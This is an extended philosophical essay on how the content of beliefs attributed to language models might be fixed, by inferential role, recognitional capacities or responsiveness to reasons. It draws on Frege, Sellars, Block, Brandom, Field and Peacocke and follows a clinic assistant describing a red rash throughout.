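# What fixes the content of beliefs attributed to language models: inference, recognition and responsiveness to reasons

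## What it takes to believe one thing rather than another

In the philosophy of mind, belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. Most beliefs are mundane, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. People actively think about few of their beliefs at any one time. Philosophers usually class belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance toward a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Hope, doubt, fear and desire are propositional attitudes too.

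A state such as belief or fear has two components, an attitude and a content, and as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* observes, either can vary while the other stays fixed. A doctor may believe that a rash is red and also believe that it is spreading, which is one attitude toward two contents. If the patient only fears that the rash is spreading, doctor and patient have different attitudes toward the same content. The content of a belief is the proposition the belief is about, so the content of the doctor's first belief is the proposition that the rash is red.

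This raises two questions. The first, about attitude, is what makes a state a belief rather than a guess, a supposition or a pretence. The second, about content, is what makes it a belief that *p* rather than a belief that *q*. A full answer to one need not help answer the other.

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's medical assistant, a chat program that runs on a language model, about a patch of skin, and the assistant writes "the rash is red". A nurse who reads the exchange says the assistant believes the rash is red. She could be wrong about the attitude, because the assistant may have no belief here and may have written the sentence much as it would write a line for a doctor in a play. She could also be wrong about the content, because the assistant may instead believe that the patient called the rash red.

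Both questions matter to anyone who relies on what a model writes. If the assistant is only supposing that the rash is red, to work out what would follow, nobody should choose a treatment based on that supposition. If it believes only that the patient called the rash red, its answer adds no evidence to the patient's own report. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers need to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. He thinks identifying the active concepts is not enough, because a system in which the concepts for killing and for humans are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal.

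Attributing beliefs to the assistant may seem to assume that it has a mind. Chalmers avoids this assumption by using a broader class, generalized propositional attitudes, which includes the "models" and "goals" engineers already ascribe to machines. He is willing to include even a thermostat's representation of the temperature. Others think the ordinary notion of belief may be broad enough to cover language models. Older writers mostly counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on the most permissive theories, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but language models might qualify on a wider range of theories if their capacity to represent things is complex enough.

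### Contents, concepts and Frege's test

The belief that the rash is red and the belief that the car is red share the concept RED. (Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals.) A concept is a component of the contents a thinker can entertain, or a building block of thoughts, as Margolis and Laurence (2023) put it in *Concepts*. They describe three views, on which a concept could be a mental representation, something like a word in an inner language; an ability; or an abstract object, such as the meaning of a word. These views can be combined, and each must still explain what it takes for a thinker to think with RED rather than some other concept.

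A good reason to approach content through concepts is that a belief can have a clear content and no obvious use. The belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola, an example from *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, would be like this, so its content has to come from the uses of its component concepts in other thoughts. Similarly, nobody has written about this patient's rash before, so if anything gives the assistant's "the rash is red" its content, it does so through concepts that are also used elsewhere.

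The usual test for whether two thinkers, or one thinker on two occasions, use different concepts goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. George Orwell and Eric Blair were the same man, but it can be informative to learn that George Orwell is Eric Blair, while it is trivial that George Orwell is George Orwell. Christopher Peacocke, whom Margolis and Laurence quote, turned this into a criterion: concepts C and D differ if and only if there are two complete contents that differ only in having C in place of D, and one of them is potentially informative while the other is not. *Frege's theory of sense* has a version for sentences, which differ in the relevant way when a rational agent who understands both can take some attitude toward one without taking it toward the other. A reader can accept that Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and doubt that Blair did without making a logical error, so ORWELL and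 BLAIR are two concepts of one person. The test requires a rational agent because a sufficiently muddled thinker can both accept and doubt anything.

Some philosophers distinguish contents less finely. On one such view, a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true. Since Orwell is Blair, the two claims about *Animal Farm* are true in the same possible situations, so they express the same proposition. Philosophers who hold this view must explain the reader's doubt by something other than a difference in content.

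The finer grain matters for the assistant. A French doctor with shaky English could look at the rash and be sure that it is red, yet doubt that it has the colour English speakers call "red". By Frege's test these are two contents, even though the colour is the same. A language model learned the word "red" largely from what people had written with it, so if there is a belief behind its sentence, it is unclear which of the two contents that belief has.

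Frege's test only tells concepts apart. It leaves open what a thinker has to be able to do to have one.

### Roles, conditions and capacities

Five terms recur in attempts to answer the two questions, and it helps to keep track of which question each is for.

A state's functional role consists of its causes and effects, including sensory inputs, other mental states and behaviour. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its functional role, whatever the state is made of, just as a hard drive is a hard drive whether it is plastic or steel. The term therefore primarily concerns the question about attitude.

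The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four typical parts of belief's role. People who reflect on premises they believe come to believe what plainly follows from them. Someone who looks at a red shirt in good light comes to believe that it is red. Someone who believes that an action would bring about a result they want comes to intend that action, if nothing outweighs the want. And in conditions that favour sincerity, people assert what they believe. Other attitudes lack some of these parts. In Chalmers's example, someone who supposes that it is raining can conclude that if it is raining the match will be cancelled, but the supposition gives them no reason to stay at home. An actor's lines are not sincere assertions. A guesser gives an answer but does not rely on it afterwards, whereas beliefs serve as "fixed points in deliberation", in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's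 phrase.

Some philosophers think functional role also determines a state's content. Others object that two states in different individuals might have the same causes and effects but represent different things, because the individuals differ in their evolutionary or learning history. One compromise is to say that causal role determines whether a state is a representation, while something else determines what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems to abandon full-blown functionalism.

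A reason-responsive capacity is the ability to form, keep or give up a belief because of evidence that bears on it. Flores holds in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?* that nobody believes that *p* without the capacity to rationally update that belief in response to such evidence. A thinker can have this capacity and still fail to update, because distraction or social pressure can keep it from operating. This requirement mainly addresses the question about attitude, and Flores uses it to tell beliefs from imaginings. But the questions about attitude and content may not be entirely separate here. Interpretationists hold that a thinker has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its overall behaviour attributes to it. Flores notes that they tie content to rationality, so that attitudes outside a sufficiently rational web would have no content.

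The inferential role of a sentence or thought consists of the inferences in which it is a premise or conclusion. For example, "the rash is red" implies that the rash is coloured and that it is not green all over. Many writers speak instead of conceptual role, which Block (1998), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, derives by removing all non-semantic causes and effects from functional role. Happy thoughts might strengthen the immune system, for instance, but that effect is not part of what the thoughts mean. Conceptual role may still include links to perception and action. One of the main disputes is whether content needs those links or whether inference among sentences and thoughts is enough.

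A possession condition states what a thinker must be able or disposed to do to have a given concept. Peacocke uses these conditions to distinguish concepts from one another. He welcomes the consequence that there can be concepts nobody will ever acquire, namely those whose conditions no thinker ever meets. A possession condition might mention only inferences, or it might mention perception.

A recognitional capacity is the ability to tell, through perception, that something falls under a concept. This ability may be part of what it takes to have the concept. On the abilities view that Margolis and Laurence describe, having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. The case for recognition looks especially strong for colour. According to *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, colour concepts plausibly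 get their content mainly from a special role in perception, but also partly from inference, since we use an object's colour to keep track of it and as a sign of its other characteristics. RED is therefore a harder test for a language model than a concept such as PRIME NUMBER.

### The assistant, and what one might ask of it

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units with a numerical weight on each connection. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how engineers make a chatbot out of one. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining it receives sequences from an enormous body of text and has to estimate the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it:

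P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but is bad at following instructions. In post-training, engineers therefore train it further on examples of prompts and suitable responses, and then on human rankings of its responses, which favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

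The assistant learned by predicting tokens, but it does not follow that predicting tokens is all it does, or that it cannot believe anything. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out post-training, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete account of what the system does. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but that is not a complete account of what our brains do. The failure of this argument is not evidence that the assistant has beliefs.

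A model's inputs matter as well as its training. Some models take only text, while multimodal models also take images, sound or video. Engineers can let either kind call tools, which are other programs whose results the model receives as further input. The assistant might therefore have reached its sentence in different ways. The patient may have typed that the rash is red or sent a photograph, or a separate image-analysis program may have processed the photograph and returned "erythema", the medical term for redness of the skin. The sentence is the same in each case, but the model has redness to recognise only if it receives the photograph itself as input.

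The model did not learn about this rash in training in any of these cases. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would hold its standing beliefs in its weights and its currently active beliefs in its activations, the temporary values its units take as they process an input. If the assistant believes that the rash is red, that belief would have to be an active one, formed from the conversation, though training might have given it the concept RED.

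Before agreeing with the nurse, we can test the assistant in several ways. It should draw the right inferences, so having written that the rash is red, it should not go on to agree that the skin has its normal colour throughout. We might also ask it to pick out the red rashes from photographs of red, brown and purple ones. And it should withdraw the claim for good reason. If the patient mentions that the only light in the room was a red lamp, that is evidence against the claim, or at least against trusting the photograph. Simply repeating, with mounting irritation, that the assistant is wrong is closer to what Flores calls sheer pressure, and giving way to it shows no sensitivity to evidence.

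Inference and recognition bear mainly on whether the assistant's belief would be about redness, and withdrawal on whether it has a belief at all. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having another. A text-only model might draw all the relevant inferences but be unable to process a photograph, while a colour sensor on a factory line can sort red parts from green ones without inferring anything.

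## Content fixed by inferential role alone

A nurse looks at a patient's arm and says "the rash is red". She adds "so the skin there isn't its normal colour", then reaches for a tube of cream. She has gone from perception into language, from one sentence to another, and from language into action. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished these moves in the 1950s. He called them language-entry transitions, intra-linguistic moves and language-exit transitions (Peregrin, *Inferentialism*, 2014). Philosophers who explain content by inferential role mostly build on Sellars, but they disagree about which of the moves fix content.

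On the narrowest theories, only inferences between sentences fix content. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, for example, William Rapaport holds that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions. Broader theories include perception and action in the role, but differ over how far it extends into the world. Block calls a role "short-arm" if it stops at the skin and "long-arm" if it extends further. When someone sees a rash, a short-arm role includes the signals from their eyes, and a long-arm role also includes the rash itself. On the narrowest theories, a thinker who has never seen anything could have the concept RED, while a long-arm theory can make having it depend on interacting with red things.

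Sellars did not count the nurse's step from the rash to the sentence as an inference, because an inference goes from one claim to another and a rash is not a claim. Nor could she learn the concept of red by obeying a rule to respond to red objects with the word "red". To obey it, she would have to recognise that an object is red, which already requires the concept. He therefore treated an observation as an opening position in a game, which a player occupies without having moved there.

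This leaves it rather open what a move is. Gauker (2025), in a chapter of *Sellars and Davidson in Dialogue*, complains that Sellars never clearly explains what the moves and transitions are. Writers after Sellars have mostly explained them either by what thinkers are disposed to do or by what they ought to do.

### Dispositions and norms

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, treats conceptual role as psychological and causal. It is what a symbol does in reasoning and in linking the senses to behaviour. His example is the arrow in a string of inner code, "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". The arrow means "if … then" because of how the whole string behaves. Alongside "FELIX IS A CAT", the string tends to produce "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL", and alongside "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL", it tends to produce "FELIX IS NOT A CAT". If the question comes up whether Felix is an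 animal, it tends to start a search for "FELIX IS A CAT". This description mentions only which strings cause which, because a description that had to mention what the strings mean could not explain their meaning.

Block thinks such a role fixes only part of content. He draws on Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes has a different chemistry. The inhabitants' word "water" has the same role inside their heads as our word has in ours, but it refers to something else. Block concludes that meaning has two factors, an internal role and a relation to things outside. Harman (1987) defended a theory with only one factor in *(Nonsolipsistic) conceptual role semantics*. According to Block, Harman needs only one because his roles are long-arm and so already include much of what Block assigns to reference.

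Both versions have trouble with mistakes. People are disposed to take coyotes for dogs, and some expect a coin to land tails because it has just landed heads five times. If every disposition contributes to content, these errors do too. Block illustrates the problem with a case from Saul Kripke. Someone who says that 57 + 65 is 5 may have made a slip in addition, or may mean by "+" a different function, one that matches addition everywhere except at 57 and 65. The answer, and perhaps all of the person's other dispositions, would be the same either way. How the person would correct the answer may not settle which it is, because those corrections are also dispositions and might be mistaken.

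Robert Brandom starts from norms instead. In his version, which he restates in *Reasoning and Representing* (Brandom 2025), to assert something is to undertake a commitment that others may challenge. If a colleague gives the nurse a good reason against "the rash is red", she is still committed to the claim but loses her entitlement to it, which she can regain by justifying the claim. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. The nurse can commit herself both to the rash being red all over and to its being green all over, but she cannot be entitled to both claims.

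On this view, premises imply a conclusion when nobody could be entitled to accept all the premises while rejecting the conclusion. Brandom adapts this from the logicians Greg Restall and David Ripley, who call such a combination "out of bounds". It fits Harman's point that implication does not determine what someone should infer, which might otherwise be a problem for inferentialists. Suppose a doctor believes that a patient's rash is red, and that if it is red the patient has a fever, but a reliable thermometer then shows no fever. Logic does not require her to conclude that the patient has a fever. It only rules out holding both premises while denying the conclusion, and she has to decide from her evidence which of the three to change. An account of content in terms of implication therefore need not predict what anybody will actually conclude next.

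Peregrin thinks these norms consist of the attitudes of many people, who treat some uses of a word as right and others as mistakes to be corrected. He compares words to chess pieces. The rules make a piece of wood a rook, and it remains a rook even if a beginner moves it diagonally. Similarly, a careless speaker can misuse "red" without changing its meaning. The normative theory handles error better than the psychological theories do, but it makes content depend on a community. Unlike Block's theory, it also raises the question of whether a chat program like the clinic's assistant can undertake a commitment at all.

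### The parrot

Brandom has long used the example of a parrot trained to squawk "that's red" when, and only when, it sees something red. He denies that the parrot has the concept RED, even if it is as accurate as any human observer. He again follows Sellars, who held that words describe an object, rather than merely label it, only if they place it in a "space of implications". For the parrot, nothing follows from "that's red", because it does not treat the remark as a reason to accept that the thing is coloured or to reject that it is green.

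In Peregrin's variant, a cat makes a peculiar hiss only when it sees a dog. We would not say that the hiss means "this is a dog". We say that the English sentence means this only because we expect the speaker to be able to do more with it. If she added "hence it lives in water", or agreed that the animal was also a cat, we would begin to wonder whether she understood the sentence.

The example is good evidence that responding reliably to things with words is not enough for having a concept. It gives no reason to think that such responses are unnecessary, or that inference would be enough without them. It also relies on a strong view about animals. A parrot that uses colour to choose ripe fruit does more than label redness, and someone who credits animals with beliefs may think it already has a simple concept. To deny this, Brandom has to hold that choosing fruit doesn't count, because the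 parrot cannot offer the fruit's colour as a reason or respond when asked for one. I suspect most readers will decide whether the parrot has a concept by whether they accept that claim.

### Field's definition, with numbers

Neither Block nor Brandom gives an exact test for when two sentences have the same role. Hartry Field did, in 1977, and Block reports the definition. Write P(A|C) for how strongly a thinker believes A on the supposition that C. Then sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for that thinker if and only if

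P(A|C) = P(B|C) for every sentence C.

Suppose a language has only three sentences: R, "the rash is red"; E, "the rash is erythematous"; and I, "the rash itches". A doctor knows that "erythematous" means "red". We can represent her opinions about a new patient as 100 equally likely cases. R, E and I are all true in 30 of them, only R and E are true in 20, only I is true in 10, and none is true in the other 40. The rash itches in 40 cases and is red in 30 of those, so P(R|I) = 30/40 = 0.75. E is true in the same 30, so P(E|I) is also 0.75.

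A student has met the word "erythematous" but has only a rough idea of what it means. The rash itches in 40 of her 100 cases. Of these 40, R and E are both true in 25, only R in 5, only E in 5 and neither in 5. In the 60 cases without itching, the corresponding numbers are 15, 5, 5 and 35. Each column below gives the student's confidence in one sentence under each supposition.

| Supposing C | Doctor, R | Doctor, E | Student, R | Student, E |
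|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| I | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For the doctor, R and E match in every row, so they have the same role. The student starts out 0.5 confident of each sentence, and she is also equally confident of both given that the rash itches. But given that the rash is red, she is only 0.8 confident that it is erythematous, because E is true in 40 of the 50 cases where R is true. The two sentences therefore differ in role for her, which seems right.

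In the first row, P(R|R) is always 1, so E can have the same role as R only if the thinker is certain of E given R. The thinker must also be certain of R given E. On the usual way of calculating conditional probabilities, certainty in both directions is also sufficient for E and R to have the same role. A reader who became completely certain that Orwell was Blair would therefore have a single role for "Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*" and "Blair wrote *Animal Farm*", although Frege's test still separates them. Field's definition can avoid this result if it allows suppositions to which the thinker gives probability zero, since the reader can still ask what would follow if Orwell and Blair were different men.

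According to Dietz, Field treats conceptual role as only part of a sentence's meaning, alongside its truth conditions, and the role constrains which degrees of belief are reasonable. Harman objected that Field's thinkers never change their minds and only shift their confidence, say from 0.67 to 0.52. Block finds this unpersuasive because, on Field's account, such a shift is a change of mind. He is more worried that the account leaves out how thinkers come up with new hypotheses. A thinker who gives up a hypothesis and invents a better one has reasoned, but degrees of belief can be calculated only after someone has supplied the new hypothesis.

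No human could do the arithmetic, either. Harman calculated that thirty pieces of possible evidence would require about a billion conditional probabilities, roughly the number of ways thirty claims can each be true or false. So Field's roles must belong to an idealised thinker. That brings back the question of error, since we have to specify what the idealisation corrects and what it leaves unchanged.

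### "And" and "tonk"

Inferentialism does best with logical words. The word "and" has one introduction rule, which states when one may infer a sentence containing it, and two elimination rules, which state what one may infer from such a sentence:

- from A and B as separate premises, infer "A and B";
- from "A and B", infer A;
- from "A and B", infer B.

The usual truth table for "and" follows from its introduction and elimination rules if those rules never lead from truth to falsehood. The elimination rules allow "A and B" to be true only if A and B are both true, so it is false in three of the four possible cases. The introduction rule makes it true in the fourth. Nobody has to point to anything that "and" stands for. Chalmers uses the same example in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, where he says that a mental symbol picks out conjunction if it plays the core role of conjunction in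 inference.

Arthur Prior thought this was too easy. In 1960 he introduced a connective, "tonk", with rules of its own:

- from A, infer "A tonk B";
- from "A tonk B", infer B.

The rules for "tonk" let us infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". A doctor who accepts that the rash is red may therefore infer "the rash is red tonk the rash is not red", and from that, "the rash is not red". With "tonk" in the language, any sentence follows from any other. No truth table fits "tonk" either. When A is true and B is false, the first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true, because A is, and the second requires it to be false, because B is. Prior concluded that rules cannot give a word its meaning, and that we must understand a connective before we can tell which inferences it allows.

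Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that Prior had shown only that some sets of rules fail to give a word a meaning. Belnap required a new word to be conservative, meaning that adding it must not allow any new derivations between sentences that do not contain it. "And" meets this condition, but "tonk" does not. Other logicians require the rules for introducing a word to be in harmony with the rules for eliminating it, so that introducing the word and then eliminating it yields nothing new. Someone who infers "A and B" from A and B and then eliminates "and" gets only A and B back, whereas introducing and eliminating "tonk" takes her from A to an unrelated B.

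I think Belnap's reply succeeds, but it changes the theory.

A word's rules no longer settle by themselves whether it has a meaning, because whether they are conservative depends on the rest of the language. The word "and" is also an unusually easy case, even among logical words. Peregrin concedes that even "or" causes difficulties. Rules that lead to one conclusion at a time allow an interpretation on which "A or B" is true when neither A nor B is.

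Words with factual content raise a further problem for this view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "Boche", an old insult for Germans. Michael Dummett suggested that its meaning lies in two rules, one for inferring that someone is Boche from their being German, and one for inferring that they are cruel from their being Boche. Timothy Williamson pointed out that most of us refuse to make these inferences and think them improper, yet we understand the insult, which is why it offends us. An inferentialist could answer that to understand the word is to know which inferences its users make. But then someone can understand a word without being prepared to make those inferences themselves.

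### Weak, strong and hyper

How far the model of "and" extends to words such as "red" depends on what one claims for inference. Brandom distinguishes three grades of inferentialism, which Peregrin sets out:

- Weak inferentialism holds that an expression must play some part in inferences to be meaningful. This is compatible with its also having to stand for something.
- Strong inferentialism holds that a part in inferences is sufficient as well as necessary, but it understands inference broadly. The step from a visible dog to "this is a dog" counts, and so does the step from a claim to an action.
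- Hyper-inferentialism holds that inference is sufficient even in the narrow sense, in which it relates only sentences to sentences.

Brandom accepts the strong view. He thinks hyper-inferentialism may work for logical words but clearly fails for a language with empirical ones. His opponents include Ryan Simonelli, who defends hyper-inferentialism against a well-known argument from swapped colour words. The dispute matters for text-only models because such a model could have the concept RED through inference alone only if hyper-inferentialism is true.

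The strong view owes some of its appeal to the broad sense of "inference". If Sellars was right that an inference can start only from a claim, then we can speak only metaphorically of inferring "this is red" from the visible presence of something red. Peregrin, who otherwise sides with Brandom, admits this. He thinks language as a whole is more like football than chess. Two people can play chess without a board or pieces, by calling out moves, because the rules describe a structure that needs no particular physical form. Football can't be played that way, because its rules concern a real ball and players with bodies. The dispute over hyper-inferentialism is then partly about whether "red" could be a piece in a game like chess.

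### Holism and composition

In a 1992 book, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised what is probably the best-known objection to role theories. They start from the premise that either all the inferences involving a word contribute to its meaning or only some do.

If every inference a person is ready to draw helps fix content, then two people have different TIGER concepts when only one of them is ready to infer "dangerous" from "tiger". No two people agree about everything, and since each inference connects with others, a difference in one concept spreads to others. The result is holism, which *Holism, Mental and Semantic* (Block 1996) defines as the view that a belief's content depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs. Suppose the doctor has a colleague who thinks that fewer itching rashes are red, so his P(R|I) is 0.6 and hers is 0.75. Field's definition compares sentences only within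 one thinker. If we extended it by requiring equal numbers across thinkers, the two doctors would mean different things by "the rash is red" just because they disagree about how many itching rashes are red.

A change of mind would also become hard to describe. Block observes that someone who accepts a sentence and later rejects it has changed the sentence's inferential role. What she rejects would then not be quite what she accepted, so she would not have changed her mind.

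If instead only some inferences fix content, an inferentialist needs a principle for choosing them. The traditional choice is analytic inferences, which are valid because of meaning alone, such as the inference from "vixen" to "fox". But W. V. Quine argued that experience can lead us to revise any statement, and many philosophers took him to have shown that no statement is true by meaning alone.

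Fodor and Lepore add that inferential roles do not seem to compose. People can understand sentences they have never met before, and the standard explanation is that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its words and how they are put together. But someone may think that rattling things and most snakes are harmless, and still infer "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake". That inference could not be worked out from what she infers from "this is rattling" and "this is a snake" separately.

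Block responds to holism by giving up the demand for sameness of meaning. Decision theorists made progress when they replaced all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief, and he hopes that degrees of similarity might do the same for meaning. The two doctors would then have very similar concepts of red, which may be all that psychology needs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that similarity still presupposes sameness. To measure how similar two people's inferential roles are, we count the inferences they share, and two inferences are the same only if they contain the same concepts. A defender would need a way to compare the structure of two people's inferences without first matching their concepts.

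A theorist who defines inferential roles by norms can say that the same public rules for "red" apply to both doctors, whatever each of them is disposed to infer. This explains well how they can disagree about the same thing. It does less to answer Fodor and Lepore's request for a principle. Everybody in a community may treat "tigers are dangerous" as correct without settling whether it is part of the meaning of "tiger" or a common opinion about tigers. This would not have troubled Sellars, who thought that laws of nature help to constitute the concepts they contain even though we accept or reject them on evidence. But if he is right, a discovery about tigers can change what "tiger" means, and the problem about changes of mind arises again for the community as a whole.

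Block answers the composition argument while keeping every inference. He suggests that a word's role could be a pair of sets: the inferences to all sentences that contain the word and the inferences from them. The role of "snake" then includes the inference from "rattling snake" to "dangerous", and the roles of the words trivially determine the role of the sentence. This technically meets the requirement, but it does not help explain how anyone understands a new sentence, because a person would need to have the sentence's role in order to have the word's. Block accepts that his proposal is not a psychological theory of how people learn or understand language.

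Theorists who prefer a privileged core of inferences can deal with both objections. Two people share a concept if they share its core, and "dangerous" is not in the core for "rattling snake". Christopher Peacocke's core contains the inferences that a thinker finds primitively compelling, such as the step from "A and B" to A, along with what those generate. Paul Horwich's contains the regularities of use that explain all the others. Neither philosopher needs to describe the chosen inferences as true by meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that other theorists also face the problem of drawing a line. If "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, then "all bachelors are unmarried men" is a disguised logical truth. Anyone who denies that there are facts about which statements are disguised logical truths must therefore also deny that there are facts about synonymy.

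A core of inferences works well for "and" but less well for words like "cat". Block notes that if we keep only the inferences that look analytic, and drop those such as "probably capable of purring", then "cat" and "dog" end up with the same role. So do "red" and "blue", since from either we may infer "coloured", and each excludes the other colours. Some theorists deal with this by taking a few terms as primitive, with meanings that do not come from inference. Block mentions the proposal that words for sensory qualities get their meanings from their "sensory content". He points out that this is a mixed theory, in which conceptual role no longer fixes the meaning of every term.

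## Possession conditions and the capacity to recognise

A core set of inferences barely distinguishes RED from BLUE, so it is natural to include how red things look in an account of RED. Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) sets out a general theory that allows this. It treats "and" much as an inferentialist would, but the role it gives to RED begins in visual experience.

Peacocke starts from the idea that a concept has no nature beyond what a correct account of mastering it determines. To find out what RED is, we therefore ask what a thinker must be able to do to have beliefs, hopes and other attitudes about things being red. The answer is the concept's possession condition, which he states in a standard form:

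F is the unique concept C to possess which a thinker must meet condition A(C).

Here F is the concept we want to explain, and A(C) is whatever condition the theorist proposes. *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* (Ludwig 1994), a critical notice of the book, spells this out as the claim that, necessarily, a thinker possesses the concept if and only if they meet the condition, and only one concept goes with that condition.

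When theorists explain what it takes to have the concept RED, Peacocke forbids them to use that concept in describing what the thinker believes or wants. Otherwise they could say that someone has RED if they can believe that things are red, which is true but useless. Theorists may still use the word "red" for the things the thinker responds to, just as a psychologist can report that a pigeon pecks at red discs without attributing beliefs about colour to the pigeon. Peacocke is trying to explain what having the concept consists in without assuming that the thinker already has it, not to define redness in other terms.

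### Conjunction

Conjunction is the concept C such that, to have it, a thinker must find three transitions "primitively compelling" because of their form. These are the introduction rule and the two elimination rules for "and", with C replacing "and", used here to describe a thinker's psychology. A transition is primitively compelling for a thinker if she finds it compelling, if she doesn't find it so because she derived it from something else, and if she can have the concept without treating the transition's correctness as answerable to anything further. A nurse who reads "the rash is red and it itches" and concludes that it itches would normally meet all three requirements. A student who accepts the same steps for an unfamiliar logical symbol because a textbook lists them meets only the first.

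Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, asks whether the phrase "because of their form" means that the form causes the thinker to find the steps compelling or that it is her reason for finding them so, and he thinks neither reading will work. If it is her reason, she apparently has to recognise each step as an inference involving a judgment with two parts and a connective. Ludwig points out that she would then need concepts of the same general kind as the one the theory is trying to explain. The causal reading avoids this, since a pocket calculator is sensitive to the form of its input without representing that form. But a defender of this reading still has to explain why such sensitivity amounts to seeing that the conclusion follows. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* goes further and raises doubts about whether primitively compelling transitions are psychologically real.

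### Red things, seen and unseen

The condition for RED has one clause for things the thinker sees and another for everything else. Under the first, she must be disposed to judge that an object she sees is C when it looks the way red things look, provided she takes the conditions to be normal and her eyes to be working properly. She must also be disposed to judge this for the reason that the object looks that way.

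The second clause applies to unseen objects, such as the rash under a bandage. She must be disposed to judge that an unseen object is C when she takes it to have the property that makes seen objects look that way. Without this clause, her concept might apply only to what she can see, and she could not think that the rash stayed red after she covered it.

Peacocke calls the look red′, or "red prime", a property of a region of the visual field. In earlier work, he wanted to use red′ to define the concept of being red, even if nobody could have the concept of red′ without already having the concept of red. Smith (1986), in *Peacocke on red and red′*, objected that this gives at most the role that is constitutive of the concept, which falls short of a definition by Peacocke's own standard. The 1992 condition is less exposed to this objection because it requires the thinker only to have red′ experiences,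 not a concept of them.

The requirement about reasons is needed because sorting things correctly is not enough for possessing a concept. Fodor imagines someone who has the concept BARKER but not DOG. If all dogs bark and nothing else does, this person can separate dogs from everything else. Showing them a dog that cannot bark might reveal which concept they are using. But no such test separates TRIANGLE from CLOSED THREE-SIDED FIGURE, since anything that falls under one must fall under the other. Fodor concludes that sorting shows possession of a concept only if the person uses that concept to sort, so sorting cannot explain possession. Peacocke's clause for RED offers a way to avoid this problem, because it identifies the experience on which the thinker bases her judgment. A technician who sorts paint samples by spectrometer readings could agree with the nurse about every sample and still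 not satisfy the clause.

No text-only model could meet the first clause, however good its inferences, because nothing looks red to a system that receives only text. Whether a multimodal model could meet it depends on whether processing a photograph is an experience, or close enough to one to supply a reason.

### From possession to reference

Whether the nurse's belief is true depends on the rash, so a theory of her concept also has to explain what the concept refers to. Peacocke therefore gives each concept a "determination theory", which assigns it whatever reference makes the judgments and inferences in its possession condition correct. For conjunction, the reference is the usual truth function, because only that function makes all three transitions preserve truth. No truth function does this for Prior's "tonk", so someone who found its two rules primitively compelling would have no corresponding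 concept, even if they thought they had one. Peacocke accepts that such illusions happen, and gives the hypothesis of absolute space as an example.

The reference of RED also depends on the world, because the thinker's judgments respond to a property of surfaces. Ludwig notes that "correct" cannot quite mean "true" here, since an experience can be a good basis for a judgment without guaranteeing that the judgment is true. He also finds it extremely implausible that only one assignment of references will ever make a thinker count as rational, and says Peacocke gives no argument for this.

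The possession condition for RED needs something to exclude assignments that are too generous, as the elimination rules for "and" do. Suppose we say that the nurse's C refers to being coloured. Everything that looks red to her in normal conditions is coloured, so her judgments about seen objects all come out true, and so do her judgments about unseen ones. A disposition to deny that a thing is C when it looks green, for example, would exclude this assignment.

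Peacocke then builds up the requirements for whole beliefs. In his example, John believes that Lincoln Plaza is square. LINCOLN PLAZA and SQUARE each have a clause for perception and a clause for other circumstances, which gives four combinations. In one, John sees that the thing before him is square and looks like Lincoln Plaza. In another, he is somewhere else and has to rely on a map to identify the plaza and learn its shape. For each combination, Peacocke specifies when John must be willing to be in a given state for that state to be the belief that Lincoln Plaza is square. The capacities that come with each concept thus jointly fix the content of the belief, even if nobody has had it before. Ludwig objects that the descriptions of these circumstances keep mentioning what John takes for granted, so they still rely on his having other beliefs.

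A thinker can also have a belief without meeting the possession conditions of all its concepts. Peacocke accepts Tyler Burge's view that deference can give people beliefs whose concepts they have not mastered. Burge's patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, though arthritis is a disease of the joints. So if the clinic's assistant failed the condition for RED, it would lack full mastery of the concept but might still have beliefs about redness.

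### Reasons for judging

Peacocke changed the theory considerably in *Truly Understood* (2008). According to Witmer's (2009) review of the book, in the new version a fundamental rule makes each concept the concept it is by specifying what makes something its reference. The rule, sometimes together with facts about the world, helps explain which judgments using the concept are rational. For example, the rule for conjunction is that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. This explains why nobody has good reason to accept "A and B" while rejecting A.

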